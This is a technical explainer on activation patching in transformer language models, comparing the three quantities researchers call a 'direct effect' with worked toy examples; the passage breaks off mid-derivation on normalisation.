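# Direct effect patching: measuring which transformer layers carry task-relevant information

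## How transformer layers pass information, and how patching tests it

Direct effect patching is a technique for finding which layers of a transformer language model matter for a task. It is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one text, replaces some of its internal values with values saved from another text, and measures how much the answer changes. Researchers use "direct effect" for several different quantities, but their definitions are all based on the same picture of how a transformer carries information from input to output.

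In *PragWorld*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) asked language models yes/no questions about short conversations and minimally changed copies of them. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other replies that he didn't. The altered copy is the same except that the reply is that he did. This changes the correct answer to a question such as "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" from no to yes. The practical question is at which layers the altered word begins to matter for the model's answer.

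### The residual stream

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and the layers then update it in turn. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

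Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ for what that layer's attention adds, and $m_i^{l}$ for what its MLP adds. Then

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

and, for a model with $L$ layers, the final vector at the last position $n$ is the embedding plus everything that any layer has added there:

$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_n^{l} + m_n^{l}\right)$$

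Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so what layer 3 adds is still in the vector at layer 40 unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, each head gives a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream, in the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it takes. An MLP uses only the vector at its own position. It projects that vector onto a larger set of neurons (typically four times as many as the vector has entries),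 applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Attention is therefore the only way one position can influence what the model computes at another.

Part of the answer to the oranges question follows from this without any experiment. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the positions before the altered word hold identical vectors in both versions at every layer. The vectors at the altered word differ from the embedding onward. Later positions start with identical embeddings and diverge only after an attention head moves the difference to them. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone, so the difference must reach that position to affect the prediction. We still don't know which layers move it or what they do to it on the way.

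To turn the final vector into an answer, the model first normalises it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product with $u_w$ is that token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

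Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are sums too. With RMSNorm, and with its learned scaling folded into the vectors $u$, the logit difference between the two possible answers is

$$\text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}) = \frac{1}{s}\left(x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_n^{l} + m_n^{l}\right)\right)\cdot\left(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the root mean square of the final vector. Each component thus has its own term, which pushes towards yes or towards no. There are two catches. The divisor $s$ depends on the whole vector, so the terms are separate only as long as $s$ stays fixed. The more serious catch is that each term depends on the ones before it. The MLP in layer 20 computes its output from everything that earlier layers have written, so a change in layer 5 alters layer 5's own term and, in general, those of the layers above it as well.

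### Three runs of the model

The usual patching experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should continue with "Paris". In this example, the first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher saves its activations, for example the output of every MLP.
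2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt, and the researcher notes the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place (say the MLP of layer 15, at the last token of the landmark's name) the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the logits shift from Paris towards Rome, the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. The patched output usually lies between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the output.

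Putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and putting corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If the answer comes out right only when components A and B are both right, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, whereas noising A breaks the answer. If either component is enough, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no effect because B is still right. A clean activation from layer 20 also depends on the earlier layers of the clean run, so patching it in can restore the answer even if the decisive step happened much earlier.

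Ablation, the older and simpler intervention, overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. This can disturb several kinds of information at once. In the Colosseum prompt, an activation may encode the landmark, but also that the text is English and that the sentence is about a location, and zeroing it disturbs whichever of these it encodes. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead change only the language, and so show where the model encodes it. Patched activations also tend to stay closer than ablated ones to values that the model produces in normal use. However, patching cannot detect a component that does the same work on both prompts, even if the model depends on it.

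Researchers can patch a single component's output or the residual stream itself. If they replace the residual stream at every position of a layer, the patched run must reproduce the answer of the run that supplied the activations, because the later layers compute only from that stream. This is true at every layer, so only replacing some of the positions can tell layers apart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes such a procedure for pretrained models. At each tested layer of the corrupted run, it restores the clean activations at the positions where the two prompts have different tokens, then in a separate run at all the other positions, and records the change in the target's logit each time. As long as only the first patch has an effect, the information that distinguishes the prompts is still at the altered tokens. Once the second patch also has an effect, attention has moved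 some of that information to other positions. The procedure excludes prompt pairs with different numbers of tokens, which could easily rule out a pair that differs only in "didn't" and "did".

### Where the method comes from

The underlying idea comes from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, one would give a patient the drug but hold the aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken with it. Both require observing the same patient with and without the drug, which is rarely possible with people.

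Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They pointed out that in a neural network it is easy to manipulate a mediator, the intermediate step through which a change has its effect. They studied gender bias in GPT-2 and some other models of the time. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues then left "nurse" in the prompt and used individual neurons or attention heads as the mediator, setting them to the values they take when the gendered word is changed. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads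 selected came from layers 4 and 5. The neurons with the largest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, so even within one study the location of the largest effects depended on the kind of component.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this into the three-run scheme, which they called causal tracing. Their example prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer Seattle. They corrupted this prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, rather than using a second prompt, and then restored one clean state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues called this an indirect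 effect, meaning the influence of the subject's name on the answer through that state. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt, and they recommended matched prompts instead.

### Present, used, written

The question about the oranges has three parts. At which layers does the residual stream contain information about the altered word? From which layers does that information affect the answer? Which components write the answer, meaning that they add a vector at the last position that raises the score of "yes" relative to "no"?

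Researchers usually test whether a layer contains a piece of information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from that layer's activations. An accurate probe establishes a correlation, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence that the model uses the information. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes on models trained on nested brackets could recover three properties at a closing bracket: the depth of nesting, the distance to the matching opener, and which bracket was the last one still open. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the attention link to the matching opener, which supplies the last open bracket, made performance collapse. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found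 the reverse in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where patching some activations flipped the count although probes could read little from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the object positions, but patching those positions no longer changed the prediction.

In a large language model, a probe can read information best many layers before patching that information has a large effect on the last layer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues between speakers of four levels of expertise, none of whom state their credentials. They took activations just before the model's next turn. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against a chance level of 25%, and its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took the activation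 difference between two dialogues that differ in one speaker's expertise, added it at a chosen layer, and used a probe at the last layer to measure how much of it arrived, where 1 means all of it. The score was 0.01 for patches at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Patches at late layers changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while those at layer 8 changed almost none.

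The model may still use the information in layer 8, because the intervention changes only one position. The partner's actual words remain in the context at all the other positions, so later heads may retrieve the original signal from them. The study also covers only one model, on dialogues that model wrote. Still, a researcher who chose the intervention layer by probe accuracy would have chosen one where the intervention has almost no effect.

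A layer can also supply information for the answer without writing it into the answer directly, as the Space Needle example shows. The state that Meng and colleagues restored at layer 15 sits at the last token of the subject's name. The logits come from the last position of the prompt, so that state is not a term in the final sum and can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries its content forward. The restored activations with large effects were those of MLPs in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name and of attention in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that the MLPs recall the fact and that attention then copies it to the end of the prompt. On that account, different layers supply "Seattle" and write it into the answer, so a method that measures only one of these roles will miss the layers that perform the other.

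## Three quantities called the direct effect

Interpretability researchers use the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" to distinguish layers that write an answer from layers that only supply information to them. But "direct effect" refers to three different measurements, which can differ in size and even in sign on the same model and pair of prompts.

The three quantities differ in what the researcher changes and what stays fixed. For the first, the researcher replaces the output of a single component and holds all other components fixed. For the second, the researcher changes the prompt and holds a single component fixed. For the third, the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at some layer and holds nothing after it fixed, as Vashistha and colleagues did in the PragWorld study.

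A change in the prompt can affect the answer by three routes, defined relative to one component, such as the attention layer of layer 20. It can go through the component and then straight along the residual stream to the unembedding. It can go through the component and then through later components that read its output. It can also go around the component, through the other heads and layers. The three usages have the following names for these routes.

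| Route to the answer | Researcher exchanges one component | Researcher changes the prompt | Researcher replaces the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the component straight to the output | direct effect | part of the indirect effect | part of the "direct effect" |
| From the component through later components | indirect effect | part of the indirect effect | part of the "direct effect" |
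| Around the component | not measured | direct effect | not measured |

In the last column, "the component" is the entire state of the layer at the positions that the researcher replaces.

### The component as the cause

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model as a causal graph in which every activation is a variable that follows from its inputs. Let $Y(p)$ be the output on prompt $p$, for instance the logit difference between "yes" and "no". Let $o_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream on that prompt, and $\tilde{o}_c$ the vector that replaces it, which may be zero or come from another prompt. Their definitions are then

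$$\text{TE}(c) = Y(p \mid c \leftarrow \tilde{o}_c) - Y(p)$$

$$\text{DE}(c) = Y(p \mid c \leftarrow \tilde{o}_c,\ \text{others} \leftarrow \text{their values on } p) - Y(p)$$

$$\text{IE}(c) = Y(p \mid c \leftarrow o_c,\ \text{others} \leftarrow \text{their values after the exchange}) - Y(p)$$

Researchers measure the total effect by replacing a component's output and letting everything after it respond. To measure the direct effect, they make the same replacement but hold everything else at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they restore the component's original output but keep the later components' responses to the replacement.

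A toy model with two layers, each adding one number to the output, shows how much these quantities can differ. On the clean prompt, layer 1 adds 2 and layer 2 adds 1, so the output is 3. Layer 2 also receives layer 1's contribution as input, and if that contribution falls below 2, layer 2 adds 70% of the shortfall to its own. We then set layer 1's contribution to 0.

- With layer 2 held at 1, the output falls from 3 to 1. The direct effect is −2.
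- With layer 2 free to respond, it writes 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, and the output is 2.4. The total effect is −0.6.
- With layer 1 back at 2 and layer 2 left at 2.4, the output is 4.4. The indirect effect is +1.4.

The direct effect of −2 and the indirect effect of +1.4 add up to a total effect of −0.6. A researcher who only ablated layer 1 and looked at the output would conclude that the layer hardly matters, although it contributed two thirds of the answer. The indirect effect offsets 70% of the direct effect, which is roughly what McGrath and colleagues measured for the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

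### Why the direct effect is a simple projection

In a real model, the researcher can compute a direct effect as a dot product, without freezing hundreds of components one by one, because the final residual vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear. Let $d = u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$ be the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, $x_n^0$ the embedding at the last position, and $s$ the normalisation scale.

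1. Before the exchange, the logit difference is

$$Y(p) = \frac{1}{s}\Big(x_n^0 + \sum_{k} o_k\Big)\cdot d$$

2. After the exchange of component $c$, with all other components and the scale held fixed, it is

$$\frac{1}{s}\Big(x_n^0 + \tilde{o}_c + \sum_{k \neq c} o_k\Big)\cdot d$$

3. Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels the embedding and every component except $c$:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{(\tilde{o}_c - o_c)\cdot d}{s}$$

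So the direct effect is the difference between the component's two outputs, projected onto the direction that separates the two answers. With the two vectors and the scale from the original run, we can compute it without running the model again.

The derivation depends on holding $s$ fixed. If the model recomputed $s$ and the exchange raised it by 10%, every term in the sum would shrink by about 9%, including the terms of components that had not changed. This could not change which answer scores higher, because RMSNorm divides all the logits by the same positive number, but it would change the margin. McGrath and colleagues therefore keep $s$ at its value from the original run.

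The other components' outputs do not appear in the final formula, so they can be held at their values from either the clean run or the corrupted run without changing the result, provided $s$ stays the same. Pearl distinguishes a natural direct effect, where the intermediate variables are held at the values they would have had without the intervention, from a controlled direct effect, where they are held at values the experimenter picks. The two are equal in a linear system, and the result above is an instance of this.

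For the same reason, direct effects add up. If a researcher replaces the outputs of ten heads at once and holds the rest fixed, the joint direct effect is the sum of the ten separate ones. If the researcher replaces every component's output with its value on a second prompt that ends in the same token, the sum is the whole gap between the two runs' logit differences, with both calculated at the same scale. Total effects do not add up in general, because the effect of replacing one component's output can depend on the state of the others.

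Additivity also shows what an indirect effect consists of. Suppose the later components are free to respond, and component $k$ writes $o_k^{*}$ where it used to write $o_k$. At a fixed scale,

$$\text{IE}(c) = \sum_{k \text{ after } c} \frac{(o_k^{*} - o_k)\cdot d}{s}$$

As McGrath and colleagues point out, every change in the logits therefore comes from a change in what some component writes at the last position. Layer 5 can alter the answer through layer 20 only if it changes what layer 20 writes.

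All of this holds for logits but not for probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the probability of "yes" from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10 points. Two components with equal direct effects on the logit difference can therefore get different scores in probability, depending on which is exchanged first.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

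Researchers often skip the replacement and compute only $o_c \cdot d / s$, the component's own term in the logit difference. This is called direct logit attribution. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, the direct effect is this number with its sign reversed.

When the replacement comes from another prompt, the direct effect is the attribution on the original prompt minus the attribution on the other prompt. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts in a set of factual statements and scored the model's most probable token. A component usually doesn't promote that token on a prompt about a different fact, so the replacement's attribution is close to zero and the direct effect nearly equals the original prompt's attribution.

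Direct logit attribution can differ from the direct effect on matched prompts because it includes a component's whole contribution to the answer, not just the part that depends on the altered word. Suppose a component contributes −1.5 to the logit difference when Noah didn't leave the oranges and +1.5 when he did. Its attribution is 1.5 in size on either prompt, but its direct effect is 3. Another component might add 2 in favour of "yes" on both prompts, perhaps because the model tends to answer yes whatever the question. That component has a large attribution but a direct effect of zero.

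The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is closely related to direct logit attribution. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after some layer, as though the model ended there. If the same $s$ is used throughout, the resulting logit difference is the embedding's term plus the attributions of all components up to that layer, and the change across each layer is that layer's attribution. The lens usually rescales each intermediate vector by that vector's own size, so the correspondence is only approximate. Applying the lens to a single component's output with $s$ fixed is the same calculation as direct logit attribution.

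### Only the answer position counts

In these formulas, $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position of the prompt. A component's output at any other position has zero direct effect, because it can reach the answer only through a later attention head.

In the Space Needle experiment, the state that Meng and colleagues restored at the end of the subject's name therefore had only an indirect effect, however large. The attention head that reads "Seattle" from there and writes it at the end of the prompt would have the direct effect, even if it only copied. The model's last MLP is followed only by the final normalisation, so its direct and total effects are equal when the normalisation's scale is held fixed.

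Poonia and Jain (2025) used this definition in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, an experiment on small Llama and Qwen models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions together with an identity, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and paired prompts that differed only in the identity. To measure a component's direct effect, they took the residual stream of the corrupted run just before the final normalisation, subtracted the component's output in that run, and added its output from the clean run. Later components could not respond to the change because they never received the new value. They measured the total effect with an ordinary patch and subtracted the direct effect to get the indirect effect.

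Two details differ slightly from the formula above. The final normalisation runs after the exchange, so $s$ can change a little. Poonia and Jain also score the correct option against the average of all four options rather than one wrong option. That score is still linear in the logits, so the same derivation applies with a different $d$.

A large direct effect does not prove that a component improves the model's final answer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input, a first component writes $x = u$, and a second component writes $f$. In one version, the second component always cancels the first, so $f = -x$ and the output is always zero. In the other, the second component writes nothing while the first works and writes $u$ if the first fails. In both versions, setting $x$ to zero gives a direct effect of $-u$, an indirect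 effect of $+u$ and a total effect of zero. But in the intact model, the first component's contribution is cancelled in the first version and is the entire output in the second. Distinguishing the two versions requires looking at what the second component writes in the intact model.

### The prompt as the cause

In causal mediation analysis, "direct" means nearly the opposite. The cause is a change in the prompt, the component is a mediator, and the direct effect is the part of the change's effect on the answer that doesn't pass through the component.

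Pearl explains the idea with lawsuits over discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which in turn affect the decision, but the court has to settle whether the employer would have made the same decision about an applicant of the other sex with everything else the same. The direct effect of sex is therefore the part that bypasses qualifications, and it doesn't measure how much qualifications matter.

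For a language model, let $p$ be the original prompt, $p'$ the changed one and $M$ the component. Write $Y(p', M(p))$ for the output when the model processes $p'$ while the researcher holds $M$ at the value it had on $p$. Then

$$\text{direct effect of the prompt} = Y(p', M(p)) - Y(p)$$

$$\text{indirect effect through } M = Y(p, M(p')) - Y(p)$$

Vig and colleagues used proportional versions of these formulas to study gender bias. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the direct effect relative to a given neuron, they put "man" in the prompt, held the neuron at its "nurse" value, and calculated how much of the increase remained. For the indirect effect, they put "nurse" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "man" value.

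If a neuron has nothing to do with gender, holding it fixed doesn't change the prompt's effect, so the prompt's direct effect relative to that neuron is the full 92.6 and the indirect effect is zero. Under the definition that McGrath and colleagues use, the same neuron's direct effect is zero. Someone who mistakenly ranked neurons by the prompt's direct effect would put the irrelevant ones at the top.

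The two vocabularies overlap on one quantity, which they name differently. If a researcher runs the model on $p$, replaces one component's output with its value from $p'$ and lets later layers respond, the result is the component's total effect in McGrath and colleagues' terms and the prompt's indirect effect through that component in Vig and colleagues' terms. This is why Meng and colleagues could call the result of restoring a single state an indirect effect, even though they let all later layers respond to it.

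The prompt's direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, unlike a component's. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing without the drug, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect of going from $p$ to $p'$ equals the direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from $p'$ to $p$. This becomes a plain sum only in a linear model. A component's effects add up because they are separated at the final sum, which is linear once $s$ is fixed. The prompt's need not, because a change that bypasses a component still passes through many nonlinear layers. Vig and colleagues found that the prompt's two effects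 came close to adding up in their models, which they called surprising.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) still use the term as it was used in 2020. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, they define a "pure direct effect" as the effect that remains when one blocks the connection from the component to the residual stream. They also note that the indirect effect has two competing definitions. Pearl holds the prompt at its baseline while changing the component. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls this the pure indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for the effect of changing the component with the prompt held in its changed state. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, denoising measures Pearl's quantity and noising measures VanderWeele's, and any difference between them is an interaction effect.

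### Replacing the residual stream

The PragWorld study's "direct effect patching" matches neither of these definitions. Vashistha and colleagues run the model on the original conversation $p$, replace the residual stream at layer $\ell$ with the one from the altered conversation $p'$, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. With $R_\ell$ for the residual stream at that layer and $\hat{y}$ for the right answer to the altered conversation, their definition is

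$$\text{DE}_\ell = P(\hat{y} \mid p;\ R_\ell \leftarrow R_\ell(p')) - P(\hat{y} \mid p)$$

They replace the stream at the tokens that line up between the two conversations.

The patch measures the effect of the whole accumulated state at layer $\ell$, although Vashistha and colleagues describe it as isolating how much one layer's update shifts the final probability. It replaces $R_\ell$, which contains the embedding and everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added to it. The later layers then process the new state and may amplify or cancel the change, so this is a total effect in the terms of McGrath and colleagues. To isolate the update of layer $\ell$, one would exchange only what that layer adds, $R_\ell - R_{\ell-1}$, and hold the later layers at their original values.

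The two works that they cite for the method define different things. Joshi, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying Commonsense Reasoning with Mechanistic Insights*, tested models on everyday activities such as planting a tree. The model had to choose the next step from two options, and each prompt had a counterpart that reversed the right choice. Their formula for the direct effect of a layer is

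$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{layer } \ell \leftarrow \text{new value},\ \text{other layers} \leftarrow \text{values on } p) - P(\text{answer} \mid p)$$

This is the component's direct effect again, with a whole layer as the component and a probability as the output. Vashistha and colleagues say they follow this approach, and they cite their dataset's ready-made pairs as an advantage. But their formula omits the condition on the other layers that makes the effect direct.

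Their other source, *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), is about inputs, not layers. It defines the average causal effect of an input neuron as the expected output when that neuron is set to a given value, minus a baseline. The expectation is over the values of the other inputs, and the hidden layers drop out of the causal graph. The PragWorld formula has the same general form, an output under intervention minus a reference output. In both cases everything downstream is free to respond, which would be a good reason to call either quantity a total effect.

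In practice, the choice between patching a component and patching the stream makes a large difference. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why models sometimes use a word they were told to avoid, reports both kinds of patch at a single position, using activations from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed, restoring the residual stream raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, the last layers tested. Restoring only a layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. The stream at layer 27 includes what all the earlier layers have written, so a large effect there is not evidence that layer 27 wrote much of the stream's content.

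Residual-stream patches can also miss layers that matter. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), patching the residual stream of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B showed that a switch in what the model is set to do takes effect after layer 16, but not that attention layers 13 to 16 bring in the information. It also missed the attention layer at 24 that suppresses one of the answers. The researchers found this layer only when they patched attention outputs separately.

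### One example measured each way

Adding a corrupted prompt to the two-layer model above lets us compare all three quantities. On the clean prompt, layer 1 writes 2 and layer 2 writes 1, which it reads from an earlier word, so the output is 3. The corrupted prompt changes that word, so layer 2 reads 0 from it, and layer 1 writes 0. Layer 2 still makes up 70% of any loss in layer 1, which is 2 here, so it writes 1.4. The corrupted output is therefore 1.4, which is 1.6 below the clean output. The table starts from the clean prompt and substitutes values from the corrupted one.

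| Measurement | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Direct effect of layer 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Total effect of layer 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Direct effect of the prompt, bypassing layer 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Direct effect of the prompt, bypassing layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Residual stream after layer 1, last position only | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
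| Residual stream after layer 2, last position only | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.6 |

The component's direct effect shows which layers write the difference between the two answers. The values for the two layers, −2 and +0.4, add up to the full gap of −1.6. Layer 2 has the value +0.4 because it writes more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, which offsets part of the change.

The total effect is the right measure for predicting how the output changes if one interferes with layer 1 and leaves the rest of the model running. Here the output drops by only 0.6.

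The prompt's direct effect measures how much of the altered word's influence does not depend on a given layer. Of the −1.6 gap, −1 bypasses layer 1 through layer 2. The remaining −0.6 is the prompt's indirect effect through layer 1, which is the same quantity as layer 1's total effect. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the gap because the toy model is linear.

Patching the residual stream measures how much of the difference between the prompts has reached the patched positions by a given layer, including how later layers respond to it. The change in this effect from one layer to the next can differ from the layer's direct effect. In this example, the effect goes from −0.6 after layer 1 to −1.6 after layer 2, a step of −1 that makes layer 2 look like a major source of the change, but layer 2's direct effect is +0.4. The step comes from the altered word. When the patch is after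 layer 1, layer 2 still reads the clean version of that word at the word's position, whereas a patch after layer 2 brings in an output that layer 2 computed from the corrupted version. The compensation of 1.4 is present in both cases, so it cancels when the two effects are subtracted.

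## How the measurement is run, and which choices change the result

Calculating the direct effect of every component requires only two runs of the model, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. In the oranges example, the clean prompt is the original conversation and the corrupted prompt is its altered copy.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save what each attention layer and MLP adds to the residual stream at the last position, the final residual vector there, and its normalisation scale $s$.
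2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Choose a component. Take the clean run's final residual vector, subtract the component's clean output and add its corrupted output.
4. Normalise the edited vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and take the logit difference.
5. Subtract the clean run's logit difference. The result is the component's direct effect on this pair of prompts.
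6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every component and every pair, and average over the pairs.

Step 3 is the exchange that Poonia and Jain made, but in the opposite direction. It uses outputs from the last position only, so the two prompts can have different numbers of tokens.

### Path patching

Subtracting and adding at the end of the model measures a component's effect on the output, but not its effect on another component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, needed both. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and which attention heads pass information to which. Their method, path patching, takes four forward passes:

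1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with one head, the sender, set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to that saved value and everything after it recomputed. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path from sender to receiver.

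The receiver can be an input to a later head or the final residual vector. If it is the final residual vector, the fourth pass only converts that vector into logits, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the output.

Path patching gives the same result as the subtraction procedure if the third pass also freezes the MLPs and both methods treat normalisation the same way. Wang and colleagues froze only the heads, so their "direct" effect includes paths from the head through later MLPs to the output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made the same choice for GPT-2 Medium. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference and a later MLP adds half of whatever the head contributes. Setting the head's output to zero then has a direct effect of −2 by subtraction and −3 by path patching with free MLPs. If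 the MLP instead cancelled half of the head's contribution, path patching would give −1.

The gap between methods should be smallest near the end of the model, where few later components can respond to the patch. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the logit lens with path patching for individual neurons in MLP 10 of GPT-2, which has only one layer after it, and the results differed only in size. Errors can be larger for heads in early layers, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026). Later attention can amplify or cancel what such a head writes. The head's output may also point towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, in which case a score based on the direct path misses that contribution.

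*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method from single paths to whole hypotheses. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter and gives all other paths activations from a different input. If the list is complete, the output should hardly change. The paper tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, on a two-layer model. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means that the patched model's loss matches the original on every example. Adding more paths raised the score to 73.5%.

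Path patching and total effects both need at least one extra run for every component and pair. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the effect from a gradient, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Its accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimate with real patches in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the two correlated at 0.946. In π0.5, one type of altered instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of any type, but a negative effect under real patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation between effects among the method's known failures. Researchers can use the estimate to choose candidate layers, but should run real patches on those layers before reporting them.

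### Freezing or recomputing the normalisation

In step 4, the researcher can either divide the edited vector by the scale $s$ of the original run or compute a new scale from the edited vector. The results differ a lot even in two dimensions. For example, suppose the final vector is (3, 1), the output is its first coordinate after RMS normalisation, and one component contributes 2 to that coordinate.

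The original scale is $\sqrt{(3^2+1^2)/2} \approx 2.24$, so the output is 3/2.24 ≈ 1.34. Removing the component leaves (1, 1).

- With the scale frozen, the new output is 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45, a change of −0.89.
- With the scale recomputed, the new scale is 1 and the new output is 1, a change of −0.34.

Recomputing makes the component look less than half as important. The vector has become shorter, so the normalisation enlarges what remains, and the other contributions to the first coordinate count for more than before. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), derive the general form. If $Y$ is the original output, $s'$ the new scale and $d$ the read-out direction, then

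$$\Delta Y = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)Y + \frac{(\tilde{o}_c - o_c)\cdot d}{s'}$$

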